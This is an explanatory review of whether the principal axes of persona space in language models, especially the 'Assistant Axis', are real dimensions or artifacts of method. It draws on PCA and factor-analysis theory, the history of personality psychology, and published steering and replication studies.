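# Principal axes of persona space in language models: real dimensions or artifacts of method

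## Personas, activations and principal components: the background

A large language model predicts how a text will continue. Its training text contains people of every sort, so the model can write in the voice of a pirate, a tax lawyer or a ghost, and researchers call each such character a persona. Chatbots speak by default as one persona, the helpful Assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the Assistant as one character that developers pick from an enormous cast in the later stages of training. Since about 2025, researchers have tried to map these personas. They make a model play many characters or show many traits, and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it does so. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which the recordings differ most. The resulting map is called a persona space, and researchers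 give its main directions names such as "closeness to the Assistant" or "warmth".

### Activations and layers

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, one step (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and another processes each vector separately. The layer adds its result to the vector, so if h goes in and the layer computes f(h), h + f(h) comes out. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

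An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model often used in this literature, each activation has 3,584 numbers. Researchers mostly look for meaning in directions, which are fixed combinations of those numbers. Their working assumption is that a concept such as cruelty has its own direction, and that an activation has a larger component along that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

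### From prompts to vectors

A role vector is the average of a model's activations over many responses given in character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) made these vectors for 275 roles. For each role, a frontier model wrote five system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, telling the model under study to be that character. The researchers asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters, for example "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

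Models do not always play along, so a second language model, the judge, graded each response: fully in role, partly in role (still calling itself an AI) or not in role. Lu and colleagues threw out the failures and treated full and partial performances as separate sets, keeping any set with at least ten responses. Then they averaged, over the tokens of each response and over the responses. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, which uses the same construction, has it as a formula. For persona p at a given layer, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) defines

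v(p) = (1 / |Q|) · Σ pool(h(p, q, y)),

where the sum runs over the questions q in the set Q, y is the model's response, h stands for the activations and "pool" means averaging over the response tokens only.

Averaging activations over answers helps isolate the character, because the activation for a single answer also reflects the topic, grammar and format. If every role answers the same questions, the topic contributes about equally to every role vector, so the differences between vectors come mostly from the roles. The balance is only approximate because a judge may reject a role's answers to certain questions, which leaves that role with a different mix of topics.

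Trait vectors add a subtraction. The recipe comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who published it in 2025 in *Persona Vectors*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out its steps. One prompt elicits the trait and a contrasting prompt suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researcher keeps the answers that pass, averages the activations on each side, and takes the difference:

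v(trait) = mean(with trait) − mean(with opposite).

Features that the two sides share, such as the language, the chat format and the subject of the question, largely cancel out. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows this procedure with five variants of each instruction, twenty questions and a pass mark of 50 on both scores. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the filter essential because the difference of averages may not give a meaningful direction without it.

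Accounts of the recipe disagree on whether a trait is contrasted with a neutral state or with its opposite. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) describe Chen and colleagues as using a neutral state. Lu and colleagues, who reused the recipe for 240 traits, print a template in which the negative instruction tells the model to show the opposing behaviour; for "impolite", it requires polite and respectful answers. The template shows that the recipe uses opposites. The difference matters because "rude minus polite" and "rude minus ordinary" can point in different directions, especially in a model that is already polite by default.

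Researchers also vary the procedure on purpose. Geng and colleagues started from rating scales with two named ends, such as joyful and miserable. A trait word alone often failed to elicit negative behaviour from the model, so they added a fictional character known for the trait (Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning"). Ten scenarios, five characters and three attempts gave 150 candidate responses for each end of a scale. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 73 per cent of a sample of responses, while the annotators agreed with one another on 76 per cent. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, mostly took activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared nine ways of building a direction for risk-taking, so "the" vector for a trait is always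 the product of one particular procedure.

### Principal component analysis

Stack the vectors as the rows of a table X, one row per role or trait and one column per coordinate. Geng and colleagues ended up with 385 traits, hence 385 rows and 3,584 columns. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive what follows. First centre the table: subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points has its middle at the origin. (Lu and colleagues call this step standardizing; in statistics that word usually implies dividing each column by its standard deviation as well, which they did not do.) Then compute the covariance matrix

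S = XᵀX / (n − 1),

where n is the number of rows. Each entry of S measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together across the descriptors, that is, across the roles or traits on the list.

Now look for the direction a, of length one, along which the points spread most. The variance along a is aᵀSa. Maximising it under the condition aᵀa = 1 leads to the equation

S a = λ a.

A direction that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S, which means that multiplying it by S scales it without turning it. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue and equals the variance along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1. Each later component (PC2, PC3 and so on) is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so component k accounts for the share λₖ / (λ₁ +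 λ₂ + …).

A case with four traits and two coordinates can be worked by hand. Suppose the trait vectors are cheerful (7, 3), gentle (5, 5), gloomy (1, 1) and quarrelsome (3, −1). Their mean is (4, 2), and subtracting it gives the centred vectors in the table below. We divide by n = 4 instead of n − 1 to keep the numbers round, which doesn't change the directions or the shares of variance. The covariance matrix then has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). So PC1 runs along (1, 1) with variance 8, and PC2 runs along (1, −1) with variance 2. They account for 80 and 20 per cent of the total variance.

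| Trait | Centred vector | Position on PC1 | Position on PC2 | Loading on PC1 | Loading on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| gentle | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| gloomy | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| quarrelsome | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 | −0.89 | 0.45 |

In this report, a trait's loading on a component is the cosine of the angle between the trait's vector and the component, as persona researchers tend to use the word. Statisticians such as Jolliffe and Cadima use "loadings" for the entries of the eigenvector, one for each column of the table, and call a row's position on a component its score.

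A reader of the table would probably call PC1 pleasantness and PC2 liveliness, but these names are not part of the calculation. Nor does the calculation determine which end of an axis is positive, because −a solves the equation whenever a does. The axes also depend on which traits are listed. If "quarrelsome" is removed and the calculation is repeated with the other three traits, PC1 rotates by about 17 degrees, though the imaginary model has not changed. PCA picks PC1 and PC2, but any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would describe it without loss, which is the starting point of the old dispute over rotation.

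Real persona data have far more columns than rows. After centring, 385 points span at most 384 dimensions, so PCA returns at most 384 components, however many numbers an activation contains. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that when columns far outnumber rows, a sample's components can sometimes bear little resemblance to those of the population. The results behind this warning mostly assume a few structured directions and a lot of noise, and averaging over hundreds of responses removes much of the noise from a role vector. But averaging doesn't address the sampling of the descriptors themselves, which were chosen from all those that someone might have listed.

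### Components and factors

Psychologists who study personality more often speak of factors, and factor analysis is a different method, although its output looks much the same. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, explain the difference through the kinds of variance in a measurement. Part of the variance in ratings of "talkative" is common: it goes along with the ratings of other words. The rest is unique, either because it belongs to that word alone or because it is random error. PCA makes no such division and builds its components from the whole mixture. Factor analysis estimates the two parts separately, and its factors have to account only for the common part. The Personality Project, a teaching resource on personality research, puts the factor model in one line,

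R ≈ FFᵀ + U²,

where R is the table of correlations between the variables, F holds the loadings on the factors, and U² is a diagonal table with each variable's unique variance.

If three words each correlate 0.5 with the other two, a single factor reproduces those correlations exactly when every word loads √0.5 = 0.71 on it, which leaves half of each word's variance unique to that word. PCA on the same correlations gives a first component with eigenvalue 2 out of 3 and loadings of √(2/3) = 0.82. Those loadings are too high, since they imply correlations of 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67. With a hundred such words, the PCA loading also falls to 0.71 and the discrepancy almost disappears. This partly explains why experts disagree about how much the choice of method matters. *On Common Factor and Principal Component Representations of Data* acknowledges the view that the two methods differ little in practice,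 but argues that their rationales are very different.

Persona studies use long lists, so inflated loadings are probably a minor problem for them. The difference in purpose matters more: Preacher and MacCallum recommend PCA for compressing data and factor analysis for finding interpretable constructs that explain why variables go together. A role vector for "pirate" contains something that other rogues share and something that only pirates have, perhaps nautical vocabulary, and PCA counts both. A researcher who reads PC1 as a trait of the model's characters is using PCA where Preacher and MacCallum recommend factor analysis.

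Preacher and MacCallum's title refers to a cautionary tale that J. Scott Armstrong published in 1967. Tom Swift, a fictional analyst, takes eleven measurements of each of 63 metal boxes, all of which depend on five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. He runs a PCA, uses a conventional rule to decide how many components to keep, and applies a conventional rotation. This gives three components that account for 90.7 per cent of the variance, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. Despite the high share of variance and the plausible names, the analysis merges density and cost into one dimension. Armstrong blamed factor analysis in general, but Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's particular choices, including the use of PCA, and show that better ones give meaningful results.

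### The lexical hypothesis and the Big Five

The methods and the disputes about them come from the study of human personality, particularly the lexical hypothesis, which holds that differences between people that matter to a community end up as words in its language. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, trace the idea to Francis Galton in 1884 and divide later research into three steps: researchers choose words that describe people, have many raters apply them to themselves or others, and reduce the ratings to a few dimensions. The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Critics have challenged every step, especially the choice of words. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 such terms in English, far too many to rate, and the studies that established and replicated the Big Five used 587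 and 435 adjectives. Usually one or two people cut the list, using their own judgement to decide which words were synonyms, too obscure or irrelevant, and Cutler and Condon cite evidence that such decisions can change the resulting structure. A rival model, HEXACO, has six dimensions, and several attempts to recover the Big Five outside Western cultures have failed.

Persona research repeats those three steps with new materials. Lu and colleagues drew up their list of roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, while Geng and colleagues took theirs from an online quiz about fictional characters and filtered it. Prompted responses and a judge model replace the raters, and PCA does the reduction. A person then names each axis by looking at the roles or traits at its two ends. Lu and colleagues report interpreting their components this way and finding most of those after the first harder to describe.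 A name like "warmth" doesn't show whether the axis reflects how the model organises characters, which words were on the list, or something introduced by the prompting, filtering, subtracting and centring.

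## What it would mean for an axis to be real

A researcher who reports that persona space has a dimension of warmth may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a subspace is stable, so the vectors vary mostly within the same few dimensions no matter who picks the questions and roles. A stronger claim is that certain axes in that subspace are privileged, meaning that something besides convention distinguishes them from all the other axes that describe the same subspace. The strongest is that a character's position on the "warmth" axis measures how warm the character is.

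A subspace can be stable without having any privileged axes. Suppose four centred trait vectors lie at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Their covariance matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0 off it, so the variance is the same in every direction, and every direction is an eigenvector. New samples could reproduce this plane almost perfectly, but sampling noise would determine the direction of PC1 each time. Exactly equal variances are rare in real data, but nearly equal ones have much the same effect.

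A privileged axis can also be given the wrong name. A model might compute one quantity for how formally a character speaks and use it in later layers. If the formal characters on the list are mostly judges and auditors, and the informal ones are mostly bartenders and grandmothers, a researcher who looks at the two ends could easily mislabel this real axis "warmth".

### Causes or summaries

Psychologists have argued about their own factors in similar terms for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlated, and explained this by a single general factor of intelligence, g. Such a factor is a latent variable, which researchers infer from what they can observe. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) distinguish three views of latent variables. Realists think a latent variable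 exists whether or not anyone measures it. Constructivists think it is a product of the human mind. Operationalists think it is only a weighted sum of scores, a "numerical trick" for simplifying data.

One argument for realism about latent variables starts from how researchers use them. Psychologists routinely ask whether three test items, a, b and c, all measure the same thing. That question makes no sense if a latent variable is just the procedure that yields it, because items a and b would then define one variable and items b and c another. Psychologists also worry about misjudging someone's intelligence, which presupposes a true value to misjudge. By the same reasoning, anyone who extracts PC1 from a list of roles and again from a list of traits, and then asks which is the better estimate of the axis, already assumes that the axis exists independently of either procedure.

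But this argument doesn't apply to PCA itself. Psychological measurement mostly uses reflective models, in which the latent variable causes the responses. For example, people agree that they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. In a formative model, the indicators determine the variable. Income, education and neighbourhood make up a person's socioeconomic status, so a pay rise changes that status. PCA is formative, as Borsboom (2006) points out, so a component score results from its indicators, as a total results from the numbers added. If the Big Five were principal components, they could not cause anyone's answers on a personality test. To claim that PC1 makes a model's characters differ, a researcher needs evidence from outside the PCA.

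A reflective model that fits well doesn't supply that evidence either. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins instead of answering test questions, and the results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model of a single ability. They also note that five continuous factors can imply the same means and covariances as six discrete types of people, so the covariances behind the Big Five could equally come from a "Big Six" typology.

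The best-known attack on factors came from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould accused Spearman and the psychologist Cyril Burt of reification, or treating a mathematical axis as a thing in the head. Principal components are one of many ways to place axes in a space, and when Louis Thurstone rotated them, several separate abilities replaced g with no loss of information. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, replies that factor analysts do not take factors for physical things. On this view, a factor is a source of variance, an abstraction like gravity or mass, and its causal role is a hypothesis for later research to test. Carroll's position is reasonable, but he concedes Gould's point that we can't infer causes from the axes of a PCA alone. Thurstone's rotation doesn't show that g is unreal either, since rotation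 would remove a real cause from the loadings just as easily.

Psychologists still disagree about whether latent variables are real. Realism predominates in work on psychological measurement, and Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* explains this as a reaction against operationalism. Many personality researchers remain unconvinced. *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (Replication Index, 2024), which defends latent variables, criticizes colleagues for "latent variable phobia" and cites one who compared latent variables to the Easter bunny in 2023.

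### Thomson's dice

If a single factor, g, accounts for all the correlations between tests, and test i has loading wᵢ on it, then tests i and j have correlation wᵢwⱼ. Any two columns of the correlation table are then proportional, leaving out the diagonal. Spearman found roughly this pattern in the data and took it as proof of a general factor. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce the same pattern without one.

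Thomson let 145 dice stand for independent causes and made up ten "tests", each of which added up the scores of certain dice. Of the dice, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Tests correlate because they share dice: one used 20 dice, another used 21, and 5 were common to both, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and some students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary pupil, and applied Spearman's criterion, an estimate that ought to come out near 1 when a general factor is present. It came out at 1.04, and a stricter version at 1.01. (The correction for sampling error can push it above 1.)

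Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which made the example look contrived. Later versions of the model leave them to chance, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Factor Analysis* (2010), a set of lecture notes, derives the result. Let there be N independent causes, each with variance 1. One test draws on each cause with probability p, another with probability q, and a score is the sum of the causes drawn. The variances are then about Np and Nq. The covariance is the number of shared causes, about Npq. Hence

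r = Npq / √(Np · Nq) = √(pq).

Suppose there are 1,000 causes and each of ten tests draws on a random 40 per cent of them. Any two tests share about 160 of their 400 causes, so every correlation is about 0.4. The correlation table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.4 everywhere else. Multiplying it by a column of ones gives 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 in every row, so PC1 weights all ten tests equally and has an eigenvalue of 4.6 out of a total of 10, or 46 per cent of the variance. Each of the other nine components accounts for 6 per cent.

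No general cause produced those figures, although anyone who saw them without knowing their origin would suspect one. The chance that a given cause enters all ten tests is 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand. PC1 is the sum of the ten scores, and a typical cause correlates only about 0.03 with it.

Tests of fit don't reveal when many separate causes look like a single factor. In the lecture notes' simulation of 50 people, 11 tests and 500 causes, one factor accounted for 39 per cent of the variance, and the standard test gave a p-value of 0.53, no sign of misfit. Repeated simulations showed that the test has little or no power to distinguish the one-factor model from the model with many causes. Several separate pools of causes can look like several factors in the same way, so using more factors doesn't solve the problem.

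*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's model as an alternative to Spearman's. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) objects that any cause able to raise the score on any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson merely cut g into small parts. The objection is partly right, because the causes in the model only ever raise scores. If each one raised some scores and lowered others at random, the correlations would scatter around zero and PC1 would no longer dominate. So the model does assume something general, a common direction of effect, but it doesn't need a single quantity that varies from person to person and moves all the scores. Thomson himself concluded only that the existence of general ability remained an open question, which Spearman's calculations could not settle.

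### From causes to features

Trait vectors could be built in a similar way. Suppose a model represents many small features of speech, such as hedging, exclamation marks, short sentences and talk about feelings, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. If each trait activates its own random 40 per cent of these features with equal strength, the cosine between any two trait vectors is about 0.4, as with Thomson's tests.

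The simplest version of the analogy with Thomson's data fails because persona data are centred differently. Centring Thomson's data removes each test's average over the pupils and leaves the overlap between tests intact. Persona researchers subtract the average of all the trait vectors, which contains the part that random samples of features have in common. Ten vectors built from such samples, once centred, give nine components that each explain about 11 per cent of the variance. Purely random overlap therefore can't explain a dominant PC1 in centred persona data.

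One change brings the dominant component back. Suppose the five pleasant traits each draw a random 40 per cent of one pool of features, and the five unpleasant traits each draw a random 40 per cent of another pool of the same size. The cosine between traits is now about 0.4 within each group and 0 between groups. After centring, PC1 separates the groups and accounts for about 35 per cent of the variance, against 8 per cent for each remaining component. With 240 traits, the figures are about 25 per cent and 0.3 per cent. The imaginary model has no pleasantness feature, only many small features that tend to occur in pleasant or unpleasant characters. A researcher would still call this axis pleasantness, and the name would predict which traits fall at which end.

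The imaginary model is divided into two pools, and other lists of pleasant and unpleasant traits would reveal the same division, so that axis is not an artifact. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model computes a single quantity, pleasantness, and uses it to select words. Large components and clean plots are compatible with either account.

### Four tests

Researchers can still gather evidence for or against each claim. They can test whether the axis replicates across samples and models, stays the same under different defensible analysis choices, agrees with an outside measure, and plays a causal role in the model's computation.

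An axis replicates if it returns with other questions, other roles or another model. PC1 of Lu and colleagues' role vectors replicates well across models. Beckmann and Butlin report that the roles' loadings on it correlate above 0.92 across three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), although later components can be specific to one model. But the three models played the same 275 roles, so a quirk of the list would replicate too. Thomson's dice would also give nearly the same PC1 for every large new class of pupils, as long as each test kept the same dice. Replication is good evidence for a stable subspace, and for a stable axis where one component's variance is much larger than the next one's, but it doesn't show whether the axis is a cause or what to call it.

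An axis is invariant if it stays the same when the researcher switches between equally defensible ways of doing the analysis, such as using a neighbouring layer, a stricter judge, or factor analysis instead of PCA. Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If PC1 turns by 40 degrees after such a switch, there is no special reason to call it the axis, even if the subspace doesn't change. An axis that passes may still depend on something that all the analyses share, most obviously the list of roles. Only defensible analyses count, so Tom Swift's botched analysis of the metal boxes is no evidence against the five quantities behind the measurements.

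The name given to an axis should be checked against an outside measure, such as people's ratings of how warm each character is. The name can be wrong even if the correlation is high. If the ratings correlate 0.7 with PC1 and 0.5 with PC2, the best weighted sum of the two correlates √(0.7² + 0.5²) = 0.86 with the ratings, because PC1 and PC2 scores are uncorrelated. Warmth is then closer to an axis that combines PC1 and PC2 than to PC1 itself. The researcher should also test other names, because an axis that correlates 0.7 with warmth might correlate 0.9 with formality or social approval. Agreement with ratings supports the name, but it doesn't show that the model uses the axis.

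Researchers test causal use by changing the activations along the axis and observing the effect on behaviour. Borsboom and colleagues explain why differences between individuals are no substitute for this test. A factor model of intelligence tests describes how people differ from one another, but however often it is replicated, it does not explain how Einstein's intelligence produced his answers. With height, a change within one person does work like a difference between two people, since platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. The philosophical point remains in dispute. Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual, and Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits that argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

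A PCA of role vectors describes differences between characters, each averaged over hundreds of answers. A single character that changes during a conversation may not move along the same axes. However, researchers can use steering to move a model along an axis directly, which they can't do with a person.

Beckmann and Butlin tried something close to this with Qwen 3 32B. They used the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over role-playing personas. In a conversation that had led the model to present itself as conscious, they shifted what it had stored about its own earlier replies by about 15 per cent along this axis in layers 32 to 47. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always answered "ghost in the machine", and the altered model always answered "language model". On twelve further questions, a judge's score for the conscious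 character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

A change in behaviour under steering is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the direction is privileged, because a push at 45 degrees to the direction that matters still has 71 per cent of its force along that direction. The pleasantness axis from the two pools would probably pass this test as well, since steering along it would increase hundreds of pleasant features at once. A sharper experiment would hold a character's position on the axis constant while exchanging the features that contribute to it. If the model uses the axis as one quantity, the relevant behaviour should stay about the same. If the behaviour changes, the axis is more likely a summary of separate features.

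Another of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments casts doubt on the name "closeness to the Assistant". They held the model near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote, but not while it processed the user's messages. During those messages, its position on the axis was nearly the same as in an unaltered run in which the character had drifted far from the Assistant. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user when it processes the user's messages. If so, the name describes the model's own character only while the model is writing, and an axis can pass the causal test even if its name is accurate only some of the time.

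### Are characters surface variation on a handful of dimensions?

Beckmann and Butlin's main question is which entities the minds associated with language models would be, if such minds exist. As part of their answer, published in April 2026, they hypothesize that persona vectors form a low-dimensional space. They conclude that the great variety of characters a model can play is "surface variation on a handful of dimensions". Their evidence is the role vectors of Lu and colleagues, where 4 components account for 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. They call this evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

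The figures support a moderately strong stable-subspace claim, more so for Gemma than for Llama, which needs 19 components where Gemma needs four. They also leave 30 per cent of the variance outside those components. Distance scales with the square root of variance, so giving two typical roles the same position on all four of Gemma's leading components would still leave them √0.3, or about 55 per cent, of their original distance apart. The difference between a pirate and a smuggler could easily lie in that remainder, and a small share of variance can matter a great deal to what a character says.

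"Surface variation" also suggests that the dimensions explain the characters. PCA can't show this, because it computes the dimensions from the characters. Thomson's model shows how a dominant dimension can arise from a thousand causes, none of which is general. Discrete types could also produce a small number of dimensions, since five tight clusters of roles would need only four components. This possibility matters particularly for Beckmann and Butlin, who go on to propose that persona space contains discrete regions, each corresponding to a coherent persona. The variance figures can't show whether the space is a continuum or a set of such regions.

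Their own definitions raise a further difficulty. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts, such as the helpful Assistant or the "evil" character that some narrowly trained models adopt. Ordinary role-play is shallower in their account. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, and research they cite found that playing historical figures convincingly left the model's internal representation of what is true largely intact. The 275 vectors came from prompted role-play, so by these definitions the low dimensionality is first a property of the space of roles, and they need a further argument to extend it to personas.

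An intervention could test the strong reading directly. A researcher could take the activations of a model playing the pirate, keep the leading four or nineteen components, replace the rest with their average over all roles, and let the model continue. If readers could still tell the pirate from the smuggler, and both from the other 273 characters, the kept components would account for most of what distinguishes the characters. If readers could only make out a few broad types, the components would summarise the cast, and the details that make each character recognisable would lie outside them.

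## The leading component and distance from the Assistant

Most claims about the leading axis of persona space go back to a January 2026 study by Lu and colleagues. They concluded that PC1 measures how far a model is operating as its default Assistant, and in the abstract they call it the "Assistant Axis". Later they give that name to a different vector, built by subtraction. The two vectors are similar but rest on different evidence.

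### 275 roles in three models

The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Each model gave 1,200 responses in each of the 275 roles and another 1,200 as the default Assistant. For the Assistant responses, the researchers asked the same 240 questions under each of four system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt. They took the activations from the middle layer.

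Full and partial performances were kept separate, so one role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". After filtering, 448 vectors remained for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. The PCA used only these vectors. The default was projected onto the components afterwards, so it had no part in determining them.

Gemma's activations have different coordinates from Llama's, so there is no direct way to measure the angle between the two models' PC1s. Lu and colleagues instead correlated the roles' loadings in one model with those in another. The table shows these correlations and some of the roles at the two ends of each component.

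| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | bohemian, trickster, bard ↔ engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster ↔ evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith ↔ interpreter, tutor, evaluator | above 0.92 for every pair |
| PC2 | chef, bartender, playwright ↔ synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, egregore ↔ procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm ↔ teenager, amateur, fool | Qwen and Llama 0.89; Gemma with either, below 0.61 |
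| PC3 | archaeologist, collector, composer ↔ teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath ↔ hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger ↔ robot, mathematician, virus | Qwen and Llama 0.56; Gemma with either, near 0 |

Lu and colleagues describe PC2 as running from collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, and from informal to systematic in Gemma. They put a question mark after each of their names for PC3. Only PC1 is clearly common to all three models.

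The components also leave most of the variation in ordinary chatbot use unexplained. On 18,777 Assistant responses from a public collection of chats, all the components together accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

### The evidence for the name

The roles at one end of PC1 resemble a chatbot at work, and those at the other end don't. To go beyond this impression, Lu and colleagues measured where the default falls on each of the top ten components. If x is its position on a component, and the roles range from min to max, then

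r = (x − min) / (max − min),

and the distance to the nearer end is the smaller of r and 1 − r. This distance is 0 at either end and 0.5 halfway between them. For PC1 it was 0.03, and for the other nine components it lay between 0.27 and 0.50.

They then subtracted the average fully played role vector from the default vector to get a contrast vector, which is the Assistant Axis of their later experiments. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the match. But at the middle-layer lower bound of 0.71, the angle between the two vectors is about 45 degrees, and about half of the contrast vector's squared length is perpendicular to PC1.

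These two findings are less independent than they look. If d is the default, m is the average fully played role, and u is the unit vector along PC1, then the cosine is (d − m)·u / |d − m|. The numerator is the default's displacement from the average role along PC1, and a large displacement also puts the default near one end of PC1.

Agreement between neighbouring layers adds little evidence, because each layer only adds to the output of the one before. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports that the order of personas along PC1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average rank correlation of 0.82 across layers, compared with 0.60 for PC2. This is some evidence that PC1 is more stable than PC2, though it comes from a different set of personas.

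Conversations without a role prompt provide more independent evidence. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, therapy-like support or a philosophical discussion about AI. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the contrast vector during coding conversations but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy. Projections onto PC1 showed a similar pattern. Both directions therefore reflect more than obedience to an instruction such as "you are a ghost".

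It is less clear that the leading component (PC1) represents persona. A regression using a numerical summary of the meaning of the user's latest message could predict much of the variation in the model's position on the contrast vector (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. Lu and colleagues interpret this as drift away from the Assistant. An axis running from practical to expressive prose would give much the same results, and it would also have engineers and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. This alternative is an inference, which researchers could test by varying persona and prose style independently. For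 example, they could ask the default Assistant for an elegy and a fully played pirate for a packing list, then check whether position on PC1 depends on the speaker or the prose.

### Why Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector

Lu and colleagues recommend using the contrast vector to repeat their work, because PC1 may mean something different in another model. They found this in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release of the Llama model they mainly studied, where PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others and the default Assistant was not at either end. PC1 was also less effective than the contrast vector when they used it to restrain harmful behaviour.

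The contrast vector can't fail the way PC1 did in Llama 3.1, because subtracting one average from another always gives a direction (unless they are equal), and the default lies on the positive side of the average role by construction. This makes the vector dependable, but its existence isn't evidence that personas differ mainly in how close they are to the Assistant. The discovery was that PCA, which had no information about the default, found a similar direction in three of the four models.

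Beckmann and Butlin have since described the Assistant Axis as the first principal component, as the original abstract does. In the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues write only that they find an Assistant Axis in the models' activation space. This version omits the words "leading component" and the claim that the axis is present in models before they become chatbots. The new abstract is shorter, so the cuts may have been for length, but the narrower wording fits the evidence better.

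The contrast vector depends little on which of the 275 roles go into it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from 30 random roles and 50 random questions. Their version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, and vectors from two of their independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other. These figures don't show that PC1 is equally stable, because an average over 30 roles can be accurate even when the direction of greatest variance among the same 30 is not.

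The vector depends on language. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in 30 other languages, the cosine with the English vector ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, and correcting for noise in both languages raises 0.378 only to 0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) = 0.41. Languages with less text on the web generally had lower cosines, a trend that also appeared in Gemma and Llama. Chinese was an exception at 0.62, despite the abundance of Chinese text and Qwen's Chinese developer.

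A language model did all the translation without human checks, and in the languages with the least text the judge accepted only 38 per cent of responses as fully in role. Poor translation or judging could therefore explain part of the difference. Even so, a position on the English axis is probably a bad measure of how close Qwen is to its Assistant when it speaks Swahili.

### Roles that enter twice

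Including two vectors for some roles may have helped make PC1 an Assistant-like axis. Gemma's PCA used 448 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 173 roles entered it twice. The minimum is 188 for Qwen and 102 for Llama. By the judge's definition, the two vectors for a role differ mainly in whether the model still calls itself an AI, so the sample contains many contrasts between the Assistant and a character.

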